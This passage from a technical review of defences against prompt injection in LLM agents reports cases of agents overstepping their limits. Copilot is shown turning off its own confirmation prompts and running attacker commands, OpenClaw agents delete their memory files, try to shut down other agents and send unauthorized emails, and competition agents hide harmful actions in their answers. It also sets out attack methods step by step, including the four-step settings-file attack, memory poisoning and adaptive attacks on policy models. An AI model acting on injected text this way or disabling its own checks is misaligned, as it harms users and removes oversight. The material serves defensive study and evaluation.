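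*Robust declassification* means that an attacker who interferes with a program learns no more than one who only watches. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives the example of a program that publishes *p* = *u* × *s*, where *s* is secret and the attacker controls *u*. If *u* starts at 0, an attacker who only watches sees 0 and learns nothing, but one who sets *u* to 1 can read the secret.

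*Transparent endorsement* means that a program may endorse a value only if the party who supplied it could have read it. Suppose Alice and Bob submit sealed bids to an auctioneer they both trust. If the system lets Bob submit "Alice's bid plus one" without seeing her bid, he always wins at the lowest possible price. The auctioneer should refuse to endorse that bid because Bob could not have read it.

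Louck uses the second term more loosely, to mean that only a trusted party may raise a label and that untrusted data can't serve as evidence of its own trustworthiness. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't account for secrecy, which the original rule depends on. Suppose a purchasing agent holds a confidential quote from one supplier, and a rival emails the agent, asking it to record the rival's price as a dollar below the lowest other offer. The agent calculates the price, and the owner sees an ordinary price and approves it. The approval satisfies TMA-NM, but the original rule would reject the price because the rival could not have known it.

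Kanniwadi and Myers also prove that, for programs their type-checker accepts, an attacker is no more powerful than one who can act only where the program relaxes a label. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on those points. The result doesn't apply directly to an agent, because a type-checker can examine the code around a language model but not the model's choices.

### Data cannot widen authority

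Wei and Xiong start from the permission a user gives instead of from memory. Before the agent begins, a trusted service issues a signed grant *γ*, which contains a set *C* of permitted effects, such as sending a summary to Alice. Each tool has a signed *effect contract*, which lists the effects *κ*(*c*) that a call *c* could have. The runtime permits a call only if

*κ*(*c*) ⊆ *C*.

The theorem is that, for a fixed grant, every effect the runtime permits belongs to *C*, whatever the data contains. This holds because data can reach the check only by influencing the call's arguments, and the runtime evaluates the contract on those same arguments. The grant and the contracts arrive on a separate signed channel, so a fake grant in a document has no valid signature and no effect.

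Suppose a retrieved document tells the agent to copy the summary to Bob. The runtime blocks this if the grant names only Alice, but if the grant allows either Alice or Bob, the document can steer the summary to Bob because the user left that choice open. A grant that fixes every argument prevents this, provided the contracts distinguish one recipient from another. Even then, data can affect whether the agent sends the summary, how many times it sends it, and the order of its actions.

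Wei and Xiong also prove a limit on repeated actions. If the runtime reserves each unit of a budget *B* before acting, the agent and its sub-agents can't exceed *B* within one task, even when they retry. But *n* separate tasks with new grants could use *nB* in total, unless another limit covers them all.

The main theorem comes close to restating the check, since a filter defined to pass only members of a set does so by definition. It is useful because it shows that a deployment depends on someone writing a narrow grant and on the contracts being true. If a mail tool also copies every message to an outside archive, and its contract omits this, the runtime permits the call and the data leaves. Wei and Xiong expect developers to assemble contracts for outside services from manifests, code analysis and observed behaviour, so the contracts remain unproved.

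### The sleeper-channel theorem and its seven conditions

Maloyan and Namiot's provenance gate checks the sources of everything in the context. They prove, under seven assumptions, that the gate lets an action *a* through only if every source is trusted (*S*(*a*) ⊆ *T*) or the owner has issued a fresh, unused approval whose digest equals *d*(*a*).

| Condition | What the runtime must ensure | In practice |
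|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Every read or write of data the model could see passes a hook | Hard, because code can bypass the hooks |
| Source tags | Tags come from authenticated channels, and the model can't edit them | Depends on every messaging and mail connection |
| Causal set | The runtime lists everything that could have influenced an action, or refuses | Hard when skills run where the runtime can't observe them |
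| Approval channel | Approvals arrive only by a route the model can't write to | Needs a separate device with hardware protection |
| Authentic approvals | The runtime verifies who signed each approval | Standard cryptography |
| Single use | A durable record prevents reuse, even when actions run at the same time | Ordinary but careful engineering |
| Hashing | Different actions get different digests, and the same action always gets the same one | Standard cryptography and a fixed encoding |

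The first three conditions guarantee that *S*(*a*) includes the tag of everything that contributed to the action. The other four prevent an attacker from forging an approval, reusing it or transferring it to another action.

Mediation is the most fragile condition, because if a skill makes system calls directly, they bypass the hooks and the gate never checks them. Maloyan and Namiot therefore require a sandbox around the whole agent. Thirteen of their tests confirm that the lines of OpenClaw code they rely on exist, but such tests can't rule out other routes around the gate. A runtime can also break the condition on tags by itself, as the coding agents did when they labelled model-written summaries as user messages.

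### What PACE certifies

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places its checks immediately before each tool runs, rather than relying on earlier review. Consider a skill that sends an email whose body the model writes. In one version, the skill's written instructions are to use a fixed template. In another, they are to copy a password from the context. The code and interface are identical, so a review of only those must reach the same verdict on both. *PACE* proves that when a review can't distinguish a safe version from a leaking one, no sound policy can use that review to exempt the skill's outgoing calls from runtime checks. The theorem doesn't apply to reviews that do distinguish them.

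PACE keeps a graph of where data came from and which operations used it. For each tool call, a path check searches the graph for routes from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect and finds links to cut, usually by blocking the call. An effect check compares the effects listed in the tool's schema with what the user's request authorizes. A verifier then recomputes both results. If it accepts, no path in the graph still connects untrusted or protected data to the unsafe effect, and every effect the schema lists is authorized.

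A further theorem connects the graph to real events. By this theorem, a chain of influence from protected data can't complete at this call if the graph represents every link in the chain, the labels are complete, and each cut prevents the dependence it stands for. Developers have to declare that the cuts work, because no automatic check can confirm it. The verifier uses the same graph-building code and labels as the component it checks, so both miss data that a tool reads without declaring it, a second call made inside a tool, and a secret that the model paraphrases.

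These guarantees apply to a strict version called PACE-C. All the experiments used PACE-P, which can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it. On one benchmark, the path check proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, and the agent could finish tasks again because PACE-P restored blocked calls. A restored call's effects are still authorized, but the guarantee that untrusted data didn't reach the call may no longer hold. PACE-P can also apply repairs without rechecking the result, and release low-impact calls that fail some checks. The evidence that PACE-P resists attacks therefore comes partly from experiments rather than proofs.

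### Assumptions the proofs share

All of these designs need authenticated channels, since a correct rule applied to a wrong label gives a wrong answer. Louck suggests encrypted connections that verify both ends, restricted access tokens or signed tool responses. Many existing tools lack this protection. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 reachable servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to services. About 41% exposed tools with no authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a standard for delegated access, and all of them had at least one authentication flaw. Even a sound channel shows only who delivered a message, so an email forwarded by a trusted colleague may still contain a stranger's words.

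The proofs also require a check on every path to a protected effect. If the real system has an unchecked path that the model omits, the theorem still holds, but an attacker can use that path to bypass the protection. The last shared assumption is that an approval counts as valid even if the approver was deceived. If the employee in the supplier example believes the fraudulent email and authorizes the exact payment, the TMA-NM token is valid and *Sec* holds, but the money goes to the attacker. *PerMIT* uses "trust" to mean "provenance and authorization, not factual correctness".

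*PerMIT*'s second theorem, *Reasoning Integrity*, makes the dependence on approval precise. It compares two runs with the same starting point, user input and random choices, but different untrusted content in memory. Let *DT* be the complete record of what the gate displayed and what it decided, and *Beh* the agent's behaviour. Then

*DT*(run 1) = *DT*(run 2) implies *Beh*(run 1) = *Beh*(run 2).

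Hidden content can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays. The proof does not show whether the person or model reviewing that display will recognize an attack.

### Implicit flows and side channels

The strongest classical guarantee is *noninterference*. For secrets, this means that nothing an outsider observes depends on them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* argues that this is too strict for useful agents. For example, a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its owner is free. The paper compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted content. It defines the agent as secure if an injection reveals nothing that an attacker couldn't also get from the reference agent.

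The paper proves in the proof assistant Isabelle that an agent meets this standard if the runtime responds to the first untrusted read by permanently revoking every tool an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys injections. An assistant that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply, but the comparison doesn't count this loss because the reference agent loses the tool too.

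In an *implicit flow*, data influences an action without appearing in it, as when the branch a program takes reveals a private value. Cecchetti and colleagues track such flows with a label on the program's current position, which records what influenced the choice of branch. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes the equivalent in agents, where untrusted content changes whether a tool runs, or which one, without appearing in the tool's arguments. In principle, one can detect this by replacing the content with neutral text and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

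In the supplier example, an email falsely stating that a real invoice is overdue might lead the agent to pay it early, to the correct account. The account number came from the registry, so *U* is empty and TMA-NM allows the payment. PACE's path check also leaves out the links that represent the agent's plans and intentions. Maloyan and Namiot's gate would block the payment, but only because it treats everything in the context as an influence, including emails that had no influence.

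A more exact rule is hard to build. *GIF* (2026) observes that any token a language model reads may slightly affect any later one, so a rule against all influence is either far too strict or requires too much computation. It proposes measuring influence and acting only when it exceeds a threshold. The threshold would have to be low enough to catch a single sentence that changes a yes-or-no decision.

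Information can also leak through *side channels* such as the timing of a message or the fact of a refusal. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which the user approves one exact reply, and injected text makes the model try to send private data first. The runtime blocks that call unless the data match the approved reply. If they match, the reply goes out one step early, so an attacker who can time it learns that they do. Approving the email tool without fixing the text is much worse, because the injected call then sends the private data and uses up the approval, and the runtime blocks the user's own reply. Wei and Xiong exclude side channels from their guarantees.

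For the policy, identity and capability stores, implicit flows matter more than timing. Suppose the maintainer's own notes include a setting that turns off approvals during repairs. A stranger's issue could lead the triage assistant to apply that setting, even though none of the setting's text comes from the issue. A gate that checks only where the new text came from would allow the write, while one that checks the sources of everything in the context would refuse it.

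## Controlled experiments, with fixed attacks and with attackers who adapt

Experiments can measure how often a real model obeys injected text and how much ordinary work a gate blocks, neither of which a proof can predict. They measure these only for the models, tasks and attacks that the researchers chose.

### How often models obey when no gate is in place

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The organizers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as a shop or a smart home, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The attacker controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email or a comment on a code change. In most scenarios, an attack counted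 as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and concealed it in its final answer.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A spoofed marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An email assistant may well need permission to mark messages as read, so a list of allowed tools would not stop this attack.

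Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. But an attacker can try many times, and at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the same model in coding environments, where attack success was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would almost always succeed, so some cases must be much harder than others.

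Some successful attacks also worked on other models. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. The most successful strategy overall was to forge the model's own reasoning, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models classify the role of a text partly by its style.

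Attackers in the competition had more help than usual, because they saw the whole conversation so far and knew the exact tool call to aim for. But the rates average over participants of very different skill, so an expert would probably succeed more often. The rates measure how often a gate would have to intervene.

### What AgentDojo can show

Many developers of runtime defences test them on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack team, each with working tools, and has 97 user tasks. A researcher pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, places injected text in data the agent will read, and runs the agent. Software then checks the simulated environment to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. An early version had 629 of these pairs,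 and version 1.2.2 has 949.

The injected text comes from templates. A common one presents the attacker's goal as an important message that the agent must deal with before the user's task. Because the cases are fixed, a researcher can run the same agent with and without a defence and measure the difference. If attack success falls to zero, the checks work on those cases with that policy. The result doesn't cover an attacker who studies the checks and then writes a new attack.

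A less obvious weakness of the utility figures is that whoever writes the policy for each simulated environment usually knows the tasks in advance. *AGENTCAP*'s policies, for example, came from the tool descriptions and the list of user tasks, although its developers froze them before the test runs. In deployment, users will ask for things that no policy author anticipated.

### AGENTCAP, PACE and ToolFence

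*AGENTCAP* requires a signed, short-lived permission for every tool call. The policy marks some arguments, such as a payment's recipient, as sensitive, and the runtime rejects a sensitive value if it appears only in untrusted data. PACE, described earlier, checks each call for paths from untrusted data and for effects that the user's request does not authorize. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) have a model turn the user's request into permissions before the agent reads anything else. Each permission specifies where every argument may come from. For example, a payment's recipient might have to match the request exactly or come from a bill the user named.

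The table gives their results on AgentDojo.

| System and model | Attacks counted | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTCAP, GPT-4o | All 949 pairs | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AGENTCAP, GPT-5.4 | All 949 pairs | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| PACE, Qwen-3.8-27B | Most successful group | 48.0% | 0% | 62.6% | 59.7% |
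| PACE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Most successful group | 99.8% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| PACE, GPT-5.6 Luna | Most successful group | 100% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | Average of six templates | 21.2% | 0% | 55.2% | 62.1% |

Each defence made a large difference in its own test, but the rows cannot be used to rank the systems. The undefended rates range from 21% to 100% because the models and attacks differ. The utility figures are not directly comparable either, because those for AGENTCAP and ToolFence come from runs under attack, while PACE reports the benchmark's overall score.

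Results for CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system, vary widely with the set-up. Its developers reported that no attacks within their threat model succeeded and that it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended system. In the ToolFence comparison on Qwen3-max, CaMeL also let no attacks through but completed only 43% of tasks when there was no attack. In the PACE comparison, attacks on CaMeL succeeded up to 36% of the time. Developers who test a rival system must choose the model and settings it runs with, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than each system's results against its own undefended baseline.

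With GPT-4o, AGENTCAP let through about 48 of the 949 attacks. Some aimed only to change the text of an answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy had not marked as sensitive, or arrived through a field that nobody had labelled untrusted. Both gaps are mistakes in the policy that better enforcement would not fix.

AGENTCAP also lowers an agent's trust score after each refused call. By default, it revokes the agent's write access after two refusals in a row and isolates the agent after three. An attacker who can't get a payment through might still shut the agent down by provoking refusals.

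ToolFence was less effective against longer attacks. It reduced attack success from 76.3% to 29.4% on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which the harmful step becomes possible only after several legitimate ones, and from 38.1% to 6.1% for poisoned tool descriptions. On a subset of tasks, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, and CaMeL took almost 13 times as long as the undefended agent.

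### Which part of PACE does the work

Li and colleagues also ran PACE's parts separately on 1,167 cases, using the Qwen model. On the AgentDojo cases, the path check alone cut attack success from 37.4% to zero, but utility fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check alone also reached zero and kept utility at 64.6%. The path check traces data without checking what the user authorized, so it blocked most useful work, which is the over-tainting problem again. No single benchmark showed the full system to be more secure than every simpler version.

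The path check did even worse on AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark in which the agent has to change its plan as it works and sometimes follow legitimate instructions from third parties. With that check alone, the agent completed none of the sampled tasks. It completed 33.3% with the full system and 66.7% without a defence. Across the entire benchmark, the full system lowered the completion rate by less than three percentage points, so the sample seems to be harder for PACE than the benchmark as a whole.

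AgentDyn is difficult for other defences too. Narisetty and colleagues note that AgentDyn's developers retested the defences Progent, CaMeL and DRIFT, and found that they had trouble setting suitable policies and blocked too much legitimate work. In the PACE comparison, CaMeL completed between 0% and 3.75% of AgentDyn tasks and DRIFT between 13% and 30%, depending on the model. PACE's developers ran these tests themselves, but CaMeL's poor result is plausible because it writes its whole program before it reads any data.

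### Laundering through memory

AgentDojo tests agents within a single session. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* introduces MEM-INV-Bench to test the laundering attacks described earlier. The benchmark plants a false item in an agent's memory and later gives the agent a task that the item affects, such as paying a supplier or sending data. Louck ran it on eight models from six companies. The laundered attacks used all three routes: the agent's own summary, a trusted tool's echo, and several planted items that agree with each other.

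The two right-hand columns cover legitimate actions, one where trusted sources confirm the value and the other where the value comes only from an untrusted source.

| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundered attack succeeds | Confirmed action allowed | Unconfirmed action allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
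| Lineage tracking | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Information-flow control | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Origin-bound labels (TMA-NM) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Lineage tracking records which items a memory came from. It resisted attacks that planted items agreeing with each other, but failed when a summary or a trusted tool repeated an item's content and hid the link to the original.

Louck built the benchmark, the winning defence and the versions of the rival defences, which limits what the comparison can prove. The information-flow result is the clearest example. Louck modelled systems such as CaMeL and FIDES as assuming that memory is clean, so nothing the agent retrieved from it carried an untrusted label. That version approves any action based on retrieved memory, and its results are identical to those with no defence. The benchmark did not test a version of FIDES that stored its labels with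 each memory, which would behave differently.

The lineage baseline likewise trusted any item whose source was unclear. In a smaller test on three models, Louck had the baseline refuse such items instead. The success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to zero, but attacks through a trusted tool's echo still succeeded 74% of the time, and the baseline blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear. This test is better evidence for origin labels than the main table, because the baseline failed even with a stricter rule.

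Louck also tested whether better tuning could make a defence that judges content effective. A model scored each memory for signs of malice, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked it. The only setting that stopped every laundered attack also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest setting that allowed all legitimate actions, 25.9% of attacks succeeded.

An ablation study removed TMA-NM's parts one at a time to measure what each contributed. Without origin labels, attack success returned to the undefended level, which was 44% for blatant attacks. Without the rule that lets confirmed data support an action, no attacks succeeded, but utility fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the log changed neither attack success nor utility, as expected, since the log only keeps records.

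Louck then connected the same monitor to Mem0, a memory product that extracts facts from conversations and rewrites them as it stores them. In 96 attack trials each, the undefended agent acted on poisoned memories 50% of the time and the defended one never did. In 96 separate trials with legitimate actions, each agent allowed 95. The labels survived Mem0's rewriting because the monitor kept them in its own record.

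To stay secure, the defence sometimes needs the user's confirmation. Louck found that the runtime always prompted the user when only one independent trusted source confirmed an untrusted value and never when two did, as the rule requires. How often users would be interrupted depends on how many independent records their organization keeps, which the benchmark does not measure. A company may have two records of a supplier's bank account, but probably only one of a new colleague's email address.

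Requiring two independent trusted sources is also not always enough, since 67% of attacks succeeded when attackers controlled both. Requiring a third source stopped these attacks, though the runtime would then ask for confirmation more often.

### Getting the poison in and out again

Louck's main test begins with the false item already in memory. MPBench, built by Dash and colleagues, measures how often an attacker can put one there through ordinary content. The researchers ran its 3,240 attacks on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, both using GPT-OSS-120B. They counted an attack as successful if the instruction or an equivalent paraphrase reached memory. They then used a second session to test whether the stored item changed what the agent did.

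| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored item takes effect | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored item takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for the user's "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition, to survive compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact that seems worth saving | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
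| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Extra step in a new skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Dash and colleagues report an average attack success of 50.46% across the two agents. This figure counts writes to memory, so it is not comparable with the AgentDojo rates, which count completed actions. Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the products gives an estimated success rate for the full chain of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

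The agents ran on the same model, so their design must explain most of the gap. The features that help Hermes remember useful information also help an attacker. Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw and begins to compact its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also places saved memories in the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

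The researchers also tested four existing injection defences. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model to screen content, did best overall, catching 67.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless content. It caught 84.4% of attacks that contained a command or a similar signal, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, on such attacks raised its overall detection rate only from 38.3% to 47.7%.

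MPBench delivered some of the injected text, such as emails and web pages, in a labelled block beside the user's request, with a notice that the block was untrusted. A real agent would fetch this content with a tool. The results also come from a single model, so the difference between the two agents is more informative than either average.

### What happens to poison over many sessions

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed one piece of injected text through a long series of tasks. They joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions. Each session started with a fresh context, so only memory linked it to the others. The injected text appeared in the result of a single tool call. They compared five memory systems by the share of sequences in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session.

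They also let a model improve the injected text. The model received a description of the memory system, tried versions of the text on separate practice tasks, and revised them using the results. These figures come from sequences within a single setting, such as banking, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent.

| Memory system | Poison stored, original text | Later session affected, original text | Later session affected, improved text |
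|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

Four of the systems stored the original text almost every time, so the differences between them arose mostly after the write. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the text word for word, but its search returned extracted facts that left out the instruction. Developers can't rely on this accidental effect of how the search works for protection, since the improved text reached later sessions in every system.

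Poisoned memories could also create new ones. An agent that acted on a poisoned memory in a later session could save a record of its actions, and that record became a second poisoned memory. A defence that labels only the original entry would miss these records, but one that applies the propagation rule would cover them.

The attack was weaker when Yang and colleagues first filled memory with about 50 harmless conversations. Letta then carried out the attacker's goal in none of the later sessions, although attacks still reached a later session in 45% of sequences with Memora. MemoryDojo provides a harder set of attacks for testing defences, but does not test any itself.

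Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found similarly high rates for attacks that arrive by email. Across five agent designs, about 98% of the poisoned emails entered memory and about 60% took effect later. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. Torres and colleagues sharply reduced these attacks with stricter rules for saving memories and a screen that reviews each memory before use. Unlike an origin label, the screen has to recognize the hidden directive in the text.

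### When the attacker knows the defence

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues designed attacks against each of twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and human attackers reached 100%. The defences tried to detect injected text or make the model resist it, through methods such as classifiers, special training, markers around untrusted text and reminders of the user's request. The earlier tests had measured resistance to familiar wording, and new wording was enough to defeat the defences.

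A runtime gate is harder to defeat this way because new wording doesn't change an email's label or the list of permitted calls. The attacker has to reach the goal through permitted calls, or else change a label, obtain an approval or alter the policy.

An attacker could realistically alter the policy in Progent, where a model writes the rules from the user's request. Because a request often leaves later steps unstated, the model may revise the rules after reading a tool's result. By default, a revision may add permissions as well as remove them. Injected text in a tool's result can therefore influence what the rules permit, even though the check always applies them correctly. This gives untrusted data an indirect way to write to the policy store, which the write gate is supposed to prevent. Allowing revisions only to remove permissions would close this route, but tasks with unforeseen steps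 would fail more often.

The Progent paper reports that the system cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. It also reports success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for attacks on the model that updates the policy, with a simulated user who approved every change.

### The 2026 reproduction of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with a much weaker model, the small open Qwen2.5-7B, which they used both as the agent and to write Progent's policy. They work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools for agents based on the same kind of enforcement. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a harmless, necessary and already approved step, to get the policy model to permit it.

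| Setting | Attack success, undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, undefended | Utility, Progent with standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack had a lower average success rate than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the disguise made the text less forceful, so the agent itself was less likely to follow it. If so, the low success rate is partly due to a weak attack. In banking, where success rose slightly, the disguise may have helped a little.

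The workspace tasks provided no information about security because the model ignored the injected text even without a defence. In one run, the agent read an instruction hidden in a calendar entry and just answered the user's question about appointments. Excluding those tasks, mean attack success was 38.7% without a defence, 6.4% with Progent under the standard attack, and 4.0% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

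The researchers ran the study three times, and the results varied little. Each run used the same tasks and attack template, so this consistency shows that the measurement is repeatable, but not that other attacks would also fail. The researchers did not try gradient-based search, which uses a model's internal calculations to find effective strings. They cite earlier work in which that method raised attack success to nearly 100% against StruQ, a defence that trains the model to ignore injected instructions.

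In this test, Progent reduced utility under attack by about two fifths. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because the policy model ran again after every tool call. Some of the lost utility probably came from using such a small model to write the policy. In the *AGENTCAP* comparison, where GPT-4o wrote the policies, the agent completed 59.6% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with Progent, compared with 73.6% undefended. Progent's generated rules often limited an argument to expected values, and so blocked legitimate calls with other values.

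Progent's results also depend on where the injected text appears. In the PACE comparison on MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, attacks on Progent succeeded 8.8% to 46.4% of the time, depending on the model.

### What an adaptive test should attack

ToolFence has a weakness similar to Progent's. When the agent proposes a call that the initial permissions do not cover, a separate model reviews it and can approve a new permission. That permission covers only the exact arguments proposed, so a successful attack would gain less than if the rules were loosened more generally. But the agent may have read injected text before proposing the call, and the reviewer has to recognize when the call serves someone other than the user. An attacker who knew the design would target the reviewer.

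PACE does not let a model change what the user's request authorizes. Li and colleagues tested it with an attack search that could learn from failed attempts. They chose 30 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker's goal lay outside what the user had authorized, and allowed up to 50 episodes for each case. The search succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE. In the defended runs, the attacks did fool the model, which attempted the attacker's call 157 times, but PACE blocked every attempt. This makes the test stronger evidence than one that uses a single fixed template.

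With only 30 cases, the true success rate could be as high as about 11%. The search used only one model and PACE's looser configuration, which its proofs do not fully cover. More importantly, all 30 goals required an action the user had not authorized, which is what the effect check tests for. The test did not include attacks that make the agent misuse an authorized action, such as sending a requested email at the wrong moment or with misleading contents.

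Narisetty and colleagues say the next step is to test attacks that stay within authorized actions. They also propose testing attempts to forge a label, persuade a user to approve a call, and extract information through side channels. They would count how often a defence asks the user for approval, since each request gives the attacker a chance to deceive the user.

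## Attacks and design flaws found in deployed agents

The experiments described so far used agents set up for research, but security researchers have also found routes into the policy, identity and capability stores of agents in everyday use. One working attack proves that a route exists but gives little idea of how often anyone uses it.

### A settings file that switched off Copilot's confirmations

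GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside Microsoft's editor VS Code. In 2025 its agent mode could create and edit files in the open project without asking. It saved each change to disk at once, with no step for the developer to review it. One of those files held the project's settings, and an experimental setting in it made the editor approve every tool call automatically. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes an attack on the policy store that used these features in four steps:

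1. The attacker hides an instruction in something Copilot will read, such as a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue.
2. Copilot follows it and adds the setting to the settings file, creating the file if necessary.
3. The setting takes effect immediately, and the editor stops asking for confirmation.
4. Copilot runs a command of the attacker's choice on the developer's machine.

The demonstration opened a calculator, and another connected the machine to a remote control server. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. A variant that hid the instruction in invisible characters worked unreliably, and models often refused it.

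Copilot asked for confirmation before running commands, but it could also edit the file that controlled whether it asked. Anderson's reference monitor was supposed to rule out this tampering. A check that refuses every agent-made change to approval settings would have stopped the attack at the second step. A gate that relies on labels might not have, because the injected text in the demonstration was in a source file. If the runtime labels files in the developer's project as trusted, everything in the context has a trusted label and the gate allows the write.

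Embrace The Red reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in August. Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk had also found it independently. GCVE's public database entry, *CVE-2025-53773*, lists Visual Studio 2022 from version 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12 as affected. According to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the possible damage is high and the attack needs some action by the user. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation in that record on August 13, 2025, so the entry can't show whether anyone attacked unpatched machines later.

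Embrace The Red found other files with similar power. One lists tasks for the editor to run, and another could be used to register a malicious tool server. Developers often use several coding agents in one project, and the agents keep their settings in the same folder. One agent could therefore add commands to another's list of permitted commands. Embrace The Red had described the same weakness in another coding agent, Amp, a few days earlier, and called it "not uncommon".

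GitHub has since studied injection through Copilot's chat extension. According to The Stack, its researcher Michael Stepankin found that Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant of the models, but he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that users need to keep confirming the agent's actions for now. If confirmation is the main safeguard, the agent should not be able to change the setting that turns confirmation off.

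### A constitution that an outsider could edit

Maiti (2026) points out in *Caging the Agents* that an OpenClaw agent can change all of its own identity files, including its operating instructions. Maiti secured nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company and drew on a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked live OpenClaw agents in a laboratory. Two of those attacks concern the identity store.

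In one case, someone other than the agent's owner persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for a Discord server. The constitution was stored in a GitHub Gist, a web document that this person could edit, and the agent saved a link to it in its memory file. The person later added "holidays" to the document, each with prescribed behaviour. The agent obeyed: it tried to shut down other agents, removed people from the server and sent unauthorized emails. It also shared the constitution with other agents without being asked.

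A write gate could have refused the link when the agent first saved it, because the suggestion came from an outsider. If the owner had approved the link, the gate would have had nothing more to check, since all the later edits were made on GitHub. The runtime would then have had to label the constitution as outside content each time the agent fetched it. Another remedy is to approve a fixed version, as L3M does with Makefiles, so that any edit would cancel the approval.

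In the other attack, an outsider changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. In the channel where the agent had already been talking with the outsider, it noticed the change because the outsider's permanent Discord user ID was still the same. The outsider then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no history, and the agent accepted the name. It deleted the files that held its memory, persona, tool settings and records of people, changed its own name and reassigned administrator access.

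This attack needed no hidden text. Both channels carried the information that would have exposed it, but the runtime left checking it to the model. Writing the owner's user ID into the agent's instructions would help, though the model would still make the comparison. A runtime that sets the authority label from the user ID would treat both channels alike, and a gate would have blocked the changes to the identity files.

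### How easily outside text reaches each file

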